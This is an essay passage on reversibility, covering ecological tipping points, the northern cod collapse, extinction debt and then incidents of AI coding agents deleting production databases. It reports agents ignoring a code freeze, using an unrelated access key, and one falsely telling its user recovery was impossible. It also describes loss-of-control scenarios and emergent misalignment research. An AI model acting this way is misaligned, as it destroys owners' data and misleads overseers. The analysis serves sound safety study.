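Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber published this inverse-square rule in 2019, and Ritchie and other colleagues applied it to climate tipping points in *Nature* in 2021. The speed of the system matters as much as the length of the overshoot. A system that moves ten times more slowly, but is otherwise the same, can stay past its threshold by the same amount for ten times as long without tipping.

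The rule is an approximation for small excesses. It leaves out random shocks, which could push the ball over the hill while the valley is shallow or absent. It also assumes that the system's future depends only on its present state and the driver. In *Memory reshapes stability landscapes*, Khalighi, Ross and colleagues (2026) modelled systems that past conditions continue to affect, as they may in soils and forests. Some of these systems returned to their original state after a brief crossing that would have tipped a system without such memory into another state. Others collapsed long after the driver had returned to normal, so a retreat that at first appears successful might still fail.

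### Ice sheets and coral reefs

Climate policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. Hayman and colleagues considered a future in which warming peaks at 1.9°C and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100. Ice sheets respond slowly, so warming might safely exceed their thresholds for a while, though how long is uncertain. Several decades of excess warmth would remove only part of Greenland's ice. But Hayman and colleagues report that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have passed a tipping point. Even a safe overshoot would raise sea level, because some ice would melt in the meantime.

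Warm-water coral reefs have much less time. A marine heatwave can bleach and kill corals within months, and a path that brings temperatures down by 2100 would expose them to decades of such heatwaves. Hayman and colleagues' best estimate of the reefs' threshold is 1.5°C, and they rate the risk to reefs as very high even without an overshoot. The University of Exeter's 2025 report on tipping points puts the threshold lower, at about 1.2°C, which the world has already passed.

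In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, however, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out that ecological change near a tipping point can be slow, and that fairly quick action could rescue a coral system already shifting to another state. Heat kills corals quickly, but the seaweed that replaces them may take longer to establish itself. During that time, people could help the fish that eat seaweed, for example by restricting fishing. They could not cool the ocean that quickly, so the chance of rescue is greatest where local pressures cause much of the damage.

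### Missed warnings and false alarms

Critical slowing down comes before a collapse when a driver changes slowly and gradually flattens the valley. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) also covers collapses in which a single large shock throws the ball out of a valley that is still deep, with nothing unusual in the record beforehand. It classifies most reef collapses this way. Another example is the Peruvian anchovy fishery, which collapsed in the early 1970s when an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, sharply reduced the upwelling of nutrient-rich water. Later analyses found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation before the collapse.

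A driver can also change faster than the system can follow. The valley then moves out from under the ball, and the ball ends up in a different valley, although a slower change of the same size would have carried it along safely. Because the valley never flattens, k never approaches zero and there is no slowing to detect. In some other systems, the valley narrows as the threshold approaches, so recovery speeds up and variance falls, and someone monitoring only for a rise in variance would miss the approaching threshold.

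False alarms have several causes. Heavy fishing and more variable weather both increase a population's variance even if its return rate stays the same. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals without any critical transition. Analysing only records that ended in collapse can also make the signals look more reliable than they are, because large fluctuations may have helped cause those collapses. Measuring the rate of false alarms requires records from systems that did not collapse.

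A shortage of data is another problem. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation. The Peter Lake team collected almost that many in a month, but a fishery surveyed once a year would need decades to collect enough for one estimate. Seeing a trend requires several estimates.

Early warning signals have performed poorly outside experiments. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plant and animal plankton separately in nine well-studied lakes. Only four of the 18 records met their criteria for a shift between alternative stable states. Most warning indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data preparation that most favored the indicators. Methods that combined several species did slightly better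 than single-species ones, while a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

For fisheries, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that variance-based signals anticipated about half of documented collapses, and that about 40% of the stocks flagged by these signals did not collapse. They attribute these figures to a survey of 230 stocks that looked for shifts in productivity, so the rates are rough. The Baltic Sea offers a better case. Signals calculated only from earlier data appeared there three to five years before the food web reorganised in the late 1980s, although the researchers already knew the reorganisation had happened. According to the review, nobody has yet tested such warnings in a marine system by setting the limits in advance, making decisions and checking them against what followed.

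Even a correct warning can come too late if the remedy works slowly. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, applied six warning indicators to a model of Lake Mendota, a Wisconsin lake surrounded by phosphorus-rich soil. To keep the chance of a shift below 5%, managers needed at least 20 years' notice, even if they could act quickly and forcefully. The notice they needed grew exponentially as their action became slower. Two weeks' notice was enough at Peter Lake because the researchers controlled the fertiliser and could stop adding it the same day.

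## Northern cod and recoveries that take decades

The algae in Peter Lake declined within weeks after the researchers stopped adding fertiliser, but northern cod numbers kept falling for another three years after Canada closed the fishery in 1992. The government first ordered the closure for two years, according to FISHBIO's *Canada's reopened cod fishery on shaky ground* (2025), but it lasted for 32 years and put tens of thousands of people out of work.

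Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The table shows the spawning stock, which is the total weight of mature fish. The last two figures come from the 2026 assessment. The earlier ones come from *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025), and most are sums of its estimates for each age of fish.

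| Year | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,508 | Highest estimate since 1954 |
| 1978 | 189 | Low point after the record catches |
| 1989 | 864 | Peak of a partial recovery |
| 1992 | 352 | Fishery closes |
| 1995 | 10 | Lowest estimate |
| 2005 | 26 | Catches very low |
| 2017 | 451 | Growth stalls |
| 2024 | 338 | Commercial fishery reopens |
| 2026 | 542 | Government declares the stock healthy |

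The stock lost 97% of its remaining weight after the closure. Regular and colleagues estimate that natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 in those years, a rate at which 8% of the fish survive a year.

Recovery took so long in large part because the stock had fallen so far. Between 1978 and 1989 the stock grew by about 15% a year. At that rate, 10,000 tonnes of cod would need 29 years to become 542,000, and they took 31. But fleets were fishing the stock heavily in the 1980s, while since 2004 people have caught less than 5% of the older fish each year. An almost unfished stock should have grown faster than a heavily fished one, so something other than fishing was slowing its growth.

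### Reopening the fishery

Canadian scientists class a fish stock as critical, cautious or healthy. For northern cod, the upper boundary of the critical zone used to be the average spawning stock of the 1980s. In 2023 they moved it to 40% of the stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. Regular and colleagues report that the 2021 stock was at 52% of the boundary under the old method and 116% under the new one, although both methods put the spawning stock at roughly 400,000 tonnes.

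The revision took northern cod out of the critical zone. The Government of Canada (2024) ended the moratorium on 26 June 2024 and set a Canadian catch limit of 18,000 tonnes. The limit rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

The scientific outlook changed quickly over the same period. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimated a 59% chance that the stock would shrink within three years even without fishing. A year later the department put that chance at 21%. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had stayed plentiful by recent standards instead of declining as forecast. The department also cut its estimate of the 2025 spawning stock from 524,000 to 449,000 tonnes after dropping recent tagging data that conflicted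 with its surveys.

The government says the 2026 decision amounts to a total harvest rate of 12%, or about 65,000 tonnes. In the closest scenario the department's scientists modelled, the stock has a 44% chance of shrinking by 2029 and a 5% chance of falling back into the critical zone. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the increase.

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the word "healthy" risks overstating the progress. The department's scientists partly agree, noting in their 2026 assessment that successive revisions have lowered the zone boundaries, so the stock's official status has improved more than the quantity of fish has. The spawning stock is now 2.3 times the limit, but only about 36% of its estimated size in 1962.

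### Explanations for the delay

The simplest explanation for the slow recovery is that people never entirely stopped fishing. Small inshore fisheries operated in most years of the moratorium, and deaths from fishing fell again when the government closed one of them in 2003. Some scientists also blame illegal or unreported catches for much of the original collapse. Using a model, Regular and colleagues attribute most of the deaths in that collapse to natural causes, mainly because few fishers returned tags from marked fish. They accept that fishers who hid their catch might also have kept the tags.

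Cold water and hunger are the main candidates for a natural cause. The sea was extremely cold in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and capelin collapsed in 1991. An index of starvation among older cod, based on their body condition, then rose to about five times its 1989 level. Later peaks in natural mortality also coincided with shortages of capelin relative to cod.

Fishing, cold and a prey shortage not caused by the cod's decline are all drivers, so the stock stays small while they persist and grows once they ease. None of them requires a second stable state to keep the stock small. Hunger even makes such a state less likely, because a smaller cod stock leaves more capelin for each fish.

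If seals eat roughly the same number of cod each year however few there are, each remaining cod is more likely to be eaten as the stock shrinks. Ecologists call this a predator pit, and there is evidence of one among cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014), in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, showed that extra deaths at low numbers can make a stock tend to shrink when it would usually rebound. The 2025 assessment of northern cod concluded that harp seals were probably not a major influence, though research continues.

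### The Allee effect

The "Allee effect" in that title is a fall in a population's growth rate per individual as the population gets smaller. Usually this rate rises instead, because the survivors have more food and space. But at very low numbers, animals may fail to find mates or lose the protection of a group.

Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, looked for the effect in the relation between spawning stock and the number of young fish it produces. One of their equations is

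R = M / (1 + (H/S)^c)

where R is the number of young fish, S is the spawning stock, M is the most young the stock can produce, and H is the spawning stock that produces half of M. If c is 1, there is no Allee effect. When the spawning stock falls from H to a tenth of H, each remaining tonne produces 82% more young. If c is 2, the same fall cuts the young per tonne by 80%.

Perälä and colleagues fitted this and three other equations to records from 1959 to 2017 for the neighbouring cod stock off Newfoundland's south coast. They found a probability close to 100% that c was above 1. Their main estimates put the threshold for the Allee effect at 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes of spawners, but the estimates fell to 62,000 to 65,000 tonnes when they used a narrower range of values in the equations.

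Even a real Allee effect does not always prevent a population from recovering. If growth at low numbers is weak but positive, recovery is slow. The population shrinks towards extinction, or towards a second, lower stable state, only if growth turns negative. The outcome also depends on how many animals survive. Stenglein and Van Deelen (2016), in *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves*, estimated a threshold of roughly 20 wolves. The population grew past that threshold, and its growth per head peaked at about 135 wolves.

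The northern cod stock seems to have grown quickly when it was smallest. Regular and colleagues estimate that the spawning stock rose from 10,000 to 35,000 tonnes between 1995 and 1999, or about 37% a year. It then fell to 23,000 tonnes by 2003, when natural mortality was high and the inshore fishery was still open. The early growth is hard to reconcile with a strong Allee effect, but the evidence isn't decisive. Many of the surviving cod had moved inshore, where the main survey could not count them, and the model behind the estimates uses a recruitment curve with no Allee effect. The scientists chose that curve after testing several.

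### Why the data cannot settle it

The cold, the loss of capelin, the closure and the fall in cod numbers all came within a few years of one another, and there was only one collapse to study. Each explanation predicts few cod in the 1990s. "Natural mortality" also consists partly of deaths that the known catch does not explain, so it can include fish that starved, were eaten by seals or were landed illegally. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) left seals out of its model partly because their effect could not be separated from that of the environment.

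Neighbouring stocks don't provide a clean comparison either. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence remain in the critical zone, and the government caps total removals at 500 tonnes a year. Off the south coast, managers closed the fishery for only three years in the 1990s. *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026) reports that preliminary data put the south coast stock at its lowest level on record. The department links this to record warmth in the sea, yet it considers the current warm phase good for northern cod.

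Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, fitted folded surfaces to cod records to explain why collapsed stocks recover slowly or not at all. The surfaces come from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* applies the same method to cod in the western Baltic, but states that field data alone can seldom demonstrate alternative stable states.

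Northern cod came back, so they were not permanently stuck, but they may have been stuck until food improved or the water warmed. Canada kept fishing very low throughout, as the Dutch kept cutting phosphorus at Lake Veluwe, so nobody knows whether the cod would have recovered under heavier fishing. Whether the cod were stuck for a time or just recovering slowly under poor conditions, a manager in 1992 would have needed to keep the fishery closed for far longer than two years.

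### How long recovery takes elsewhere

Cod were a severe case, but recoveries that take decades are common. In *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, Jones and Schmitz (2009) reviewed 240 studies of ecosystems after disturbances such as logging, farming, oil spills and trawling. In 83 of the studies, everything the researchers measured had recovered. In 90 only some of it had, and in 67 none had. Forests took an average of 42 years to recover, and the sea floor typically took about ten. Jones and Schmitz concluded that most ecosystems could recover within decades if people let them. They also thought that many of the studies that found no recovery had ended too soon to tell.

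Jones, Jones and colleagues (2018) reached a less hopeful conclusion in a larger review, *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems*. They combined 400 studies and found that ecosystems move towards recovery but rarely complete it, and that progress slows over time. Active restoration, such as replanting, did not consistently make recovery faster or more complete than ending the disturbance alone. The evidence for that comparison is weak, because few studies tested both approaches at the same place, and people may choose to intervene where natural recovery is already failing.

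Even a complete recovery leaves a loss behind it. Suppose that a wood regrows at a steady pace over 40 years. Its wildlife and the people who use it will have lost the equivalent of 20 years of full-grown wood. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017) call this accumulated shortfall a recovery debt, in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*. Using 3,035 sampling plots around the world, they estimated how far recovering ecosystems fell short of undisturbed ones in an average year:

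| What they measured | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|
| Number of organisms | 46–51% |
| Species diversity | 27–33% |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% |

The date of recovery therefore depends on what people measure. In *Multidimensional tropical forest recovery*, Poorter, Craven and colleagues (2021) followed 12 attributes of forests regrowing on abandoned land at 77 sites. Soils regained 90% of their old-growth condition in less than ten years. The forests' structure and number of species took 25 to 60 years, and their total mass and mix of species took more than 120.

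The choice of baseline matters as much. An undisturbed plot nearby may have changed since the damage began, and old records may describe a time when people had already altered the place. Northern cod have passed the government's threshold for a healthy stock, but the stock is still less than half the size it was in the early 1960s.

### Extinction

The cod stock regrew from survivors, including a group that wintered in Smith Sound, an inlet on Newfoundland's east coast. An extinct species cannot regrow, however far people reduce the cause of its decline or however long they wait. People can sometimes reverse the loss of a single population by bringing in animals from elsewhere.

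Extinction often comes long after the damage that causes it. In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), Tilman, May and colleagues modelled species competing for patches of habitat. Destroying some patches doomed certain species that were still abundant in the rest, but they took generations to disappear. An extinction debt is the set of extinctions that will happen under present conditions but have not happened yet.

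Estonia's limestone grasslands appear to carry such a debt. Helm, Hanski and Pärtel (2006), in *Slow response of plant species richness to habitat loss and fragmentation*, surveyed 35 of them. The number of specialist plant species in each grassland correlated with its size and connectivity 70 years earlier, but not with its present size and connectivity. The researchers estimated that the grasslands that had shrunk most would eventually lose about 40% of their species.

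While those plants survive, people can still prevent many of the expected losses by clearing scrub, bringing back grazing animals and reconnecting the fragments. The delay also makes the danger easy to miss, because a species count taken today still includes the plants expected to disappear. The estimate depends on the less damaged grasslands having already reached their final number of species, which is difficult to check.

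Biologists have tried to reverse extinction itself, with limited results. In 2003 a Spanish team cloned a bucardo, a subspecies of wild goat whose last member had died three years before, but the kid died of lung defects within minutes. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced three "dire wolf" pups. They were grey wolves with 20 genetic edits meant to imitate the extinct species, so they had some of its traits but very little of its genome. Cloning has done more for species that still exist. Every black-footed ferret bred in captivity descended from seven animals until 2020, when scientists cloned an eighth from cells that a zoo had frozen in 1988.

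## Deleted databases and scales for grading AI incidents

People can restore deleted data only from a saved copy, much as scientists needed the zoo's frozen cells to clone the ferret. Since 2025, AI coding agents, which write and run software commands with little supervision, have deleted several working databases. These incidents are minor compared with the failures that worry governments, but the people involved recorded what recovery took.

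### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had imposed a code freeze, which forbids changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live ("production") database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

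When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. In two posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin writes first that the tool had said recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, and then that the rollback had worked after all.

Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed it was restored from a backup. According to SFist, Replit blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination", the usual word for an AI model's fluent false statements. The Stack noticed that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes, so the deletion had been easy to undo all along. The loss could still have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim and abandoned the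 old project.

### Backups that vanished with the data

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, came closer to a permanent loss on 26 February 2026. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, was managing his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a list of what already exists. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he traces the incident to having left that list on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began building everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old list across. The agent replaced the new list with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which now applied to the real system.

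The command removed two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also removed the automatic backups, which Grigorev had assumed would survive the database's deletion. Upgrading his support plan with his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that his console did not show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, he had to consider that the records of older courses might be permanently lost.

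On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a mismatch in login credentials while working in a test environment. The agent was the tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

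Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it, but the next morning the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full. The recovery did not make up for the Saturday already lost, a small example of what ecologists call a recovery debt.

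### One command, several outcomes

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent the same request through Railway's programming interface, where it took effect at once and could not be undone. But Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of fire or hardware failure, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane could therefore have undone the same deletion with one click, recovered his data after a few days, or lost his whole database, depending on how the agent sent the request and which copies Railway had kept.

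Some owners do lose data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who recovered the files through Dropbox, a file-storage service.

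| Incident | What survived | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Earlier versions that the agent had reported destroyed | Database restored |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | A snapshot that only AWS staff could see | Complete after 24 hours, with a cloud bill about 10% higher |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A three-month-old backup and Railway's own copies | Partial at first, apparently complete by 27 April |
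| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Backups of some of the data | Partial |
| Baude, November 2026 | Copies on Dropbox | Files recovered |

People chose to publicise these five cases, so they can't show how often agents delete data or how often the owners get it back. The ecological definitions fit them badly. Databases don't grow back naturally, so all five deletions were irreversible by the IPCC's definition. Time helps only by giving someone a chance to find a copy.

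In these deletions, losing data is easy to confuse with losing the means to restore it. Lemkin lost only the data. Grigorev and Crane appeared to lose both at once, because the command that removed the data also removed the backups within their reach. They were saved because other people held copies that the agents' commands hadn't erased.

### A score for partial reversibility

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed relative reachability, a measure that treats reversibility as a matter of degree. They wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The measure compares the situations ("states") an agent could still reach after an action with those it could have reached otherwise.

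A state that the agent can reach in n steps gets the score

gⁿ

where g is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99, a state a hundred steps away scores 0.37, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty for an action is the reachability it costs, averaged over all states:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

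R(now, s) is the score of state s from the agent's current state, and R(baseline, s) is its score from a comparison state, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Replacing negative differences with zero prevents the agent from offsetting the destruction of one option by opening up another.

In a hypothetical world with only two states, a database is either intact or deleted, and an agent deletes it. Before the deletion, the intact state was zero steps away and scored 1. If an undo button can restore the database in one step, the intact state now scores 0.99, and the penalty is half of the 0.01 lost, or 0.005. The deleted state has become easier to reach, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The same deletion has a penalty of 0.32 if restoring a backup takes a hundred steps, and 0.5 if no copy exists.

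The choice of g determines how much a slow recovery counts. The table gives the reachability that the intact state loses.

| Steps needed to recover | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 | g = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.63 |
| Recovery impossible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When g is 0.9, taking a hundred steps to recover is hardly better than never recovering, but when g is 0.999, it is a modest setback. Like the IPCC's "time scale of interest", g determines how slow a recovery can be before it hardly counts, and someone has to choose it for the same reason. If g is exactly 1, the penalty applies only to permanent losses, however long recovery from other losses takes.

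The choice of baseline needs as much care. If the agent compares the present with the state in which it started, it has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone, such as a person eating their lunch. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem but can create another. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting its reward the agent could lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A later version of the method avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

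Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where a computer can list every state. A cloud server has far too many states to list, and the average gives an intact customer database no more weight than any other arrangement of the disk. The penalty also counts only the steps the agent itself can take. Grigorev's agent could not have restored the hidden snapshot in any number of steps, so by this measure the loss was total, although AWS staff reversed it in a day.

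A harder problem is that the agent must know what its action will do. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this guess would account for the error. An agent that expects to delete only disposable test data calculates a penalty close to zero and proceeds.

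### Making agents' actions undoable

Companies have mostly dealt with this by changing the systems around the agent so that a wrong guess does less damage. Within days of Lemkin's posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and production databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can now restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 days on the Core plan, or 28 days on more expensive plans. If a customer notices a deletion after that period, the loss may be permanent.

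Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for those made through its dashboard, and it delays the deletion of backups too. It also plans to make clear what each access key can do. Crane complained that every key could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that it wasn't obvious which one to pick when creating a key.

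Grigorev's precautions are more thorough. He keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, so that no single command can remove both the data and the copies. Every night an automatic job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He now runs every destructive command himself. He also switched on deletion protection, but he notes that anyone with the right access can turn it off. A way to undo a deletion therefore works only if the agent lacks permission to remove it and someone notices the damage in time.

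Developers cannot build an undo function for some actions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, whose grading scale comes next, mention that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before making purchases or sending emails, because neither is reversible. A shop may refund a purchase, but a backup cannot undo an email once the recipient has read it.

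### Apollo's three grades

Restoring a database takes hours or days. Governments are more concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a scale for such events in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. In it, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three grades:

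- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

On this scale, the Replit deletion is a Deviation. In the example given for the middle grade, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

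Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what writers mean by loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate. Half of the estimates came from existing research on similar events, and the rest were the team's own rough calculations. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

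They then plotted the scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

A $10,000 accident scores 27, and doubling the cost adds only about two points. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is 62, or about $1.4 billion. This is the threshold an American government risk assessment used for counting a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion and scores 71.

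Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every point therefore has the same score on both axes. The graph cannot show that a market crash was very expensive but ended within the hour, or that a self-copying program did little harm but resisted removal for years. Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ, but think they are nearly equivalent in these 12 cases. They also call economic impact an imperfect proxy and invite others to find a better one.

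For anyone interested in recovery, the definition of persistence is a bigger limitation than the shared numbers. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes while they are falling, which leaves out the work of standing them up again. Applied to a polluted lake, the scale would measure how hard it is to stop the pollution but not how long the water stays murky. The PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds, so it had almost no persistence by this definition, and would have had almost none even if Railway had kept no copy.

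None of the 12 scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion line, and Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover today's incidents. That usage is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. People who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe a lost customer list, so the gap on the graph may only reflect what they choose to write about. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may also be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

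### "No clear path" and "extremely costly"

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. The 2025 edition included the condition "with no clear path to regaining control", which the 2026 edition changed to "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

The 2025 wording depends on what people know. Crane had no clear path to his data for more than 30 hours, although the data was recoverable throughout. Similarly, an AI system could have met the 2025 definition one day and not the next, because an engineer had found the off switch. The new wording depends instead on what recovery would require, so it includes cases in which everyone knows how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous, for example because it would mean shutting down a national power grid. It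 also makes clear that some losses of control are reversible, which the 2025 wording did not.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first classifies scenarios by the two halves of the new definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system and recovering afterwards. If it would be impossible, such a plan can't help, and only work done beforehand is useful. Some of that work could move a scenario from the impossible class to the costly one. For example, fitting power stations with physical shutdown switches that only people can operate might make it possible to regain control.

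Gruetzemacher's "impossible" is also broader than Apollo's top grade because it includes futures in which humanity survives but never regains control. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain. An AI takeover that people survived would therefore count as permanent on Gruetzemacher's scale but has no obvious grade on Apollo's.

Neither edition puts a figure on "extremely costly", and the boundary with "impossible" may be visible only in hindsight. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND report that company policies also lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

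### Reversibility in law and company policy

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk AI systems. One criterion it must consider is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome with the technical solutions available. Unlike the IPCC's definition, this criterion counts repair by people. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A company could therefore argue that a deleted sales record is a minor matter because it has backups, but not that a harmful medical decision is minor because doctors later changed it.

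The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to last, though elsewhere the code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. Read literally, the definition would cover the Replit deletion, since Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant this, because the code also requires a systemic risk to have a significant effect on the European market.

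Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, addresses the model instead of the developer. It tells Claude to consider how reversible, severe and widespread a harm would be. When Claude works with little supervision, it should take special care over destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when stopping to ask a person is most worth the delay. The constitution also applies the test of reversibility to power, out of concern that someone might entrench themselves almost permanently.

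Claude models carried out all four of the 2026 deletions in the table above after Anthropic had published this guidance. Those cases don't show how many other deletions the guidance prevented, but a developer who relies on it still needs a backup that the agent cannot reach.

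## Retraining a model that has learned bad behaviour

A developer whose AI model starts to behave badly can restore a copy saved before the problem began, as the owners of the deleted databases did. Often the developer would rather keep the model and train it further on better data. The model then retains effects of its earlier training, as a lake retains old mud, and these may influence the result.

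A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed when training stops, so a model that has learned bad behaviour doesn't recover on its own. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, can both cause the damage and repair it, so it acts as the driver. To show hysteresis, researchers would have to bring two copies of a model to the same final training conditions by different routes and find that the copies still behave differently.

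### Emergent misalignment and its quick repair

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task "emergent misalignment".

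Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. When they asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. They scored each model by the share of its answers to 44 test questions that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model trained on insecure code started above 10%.

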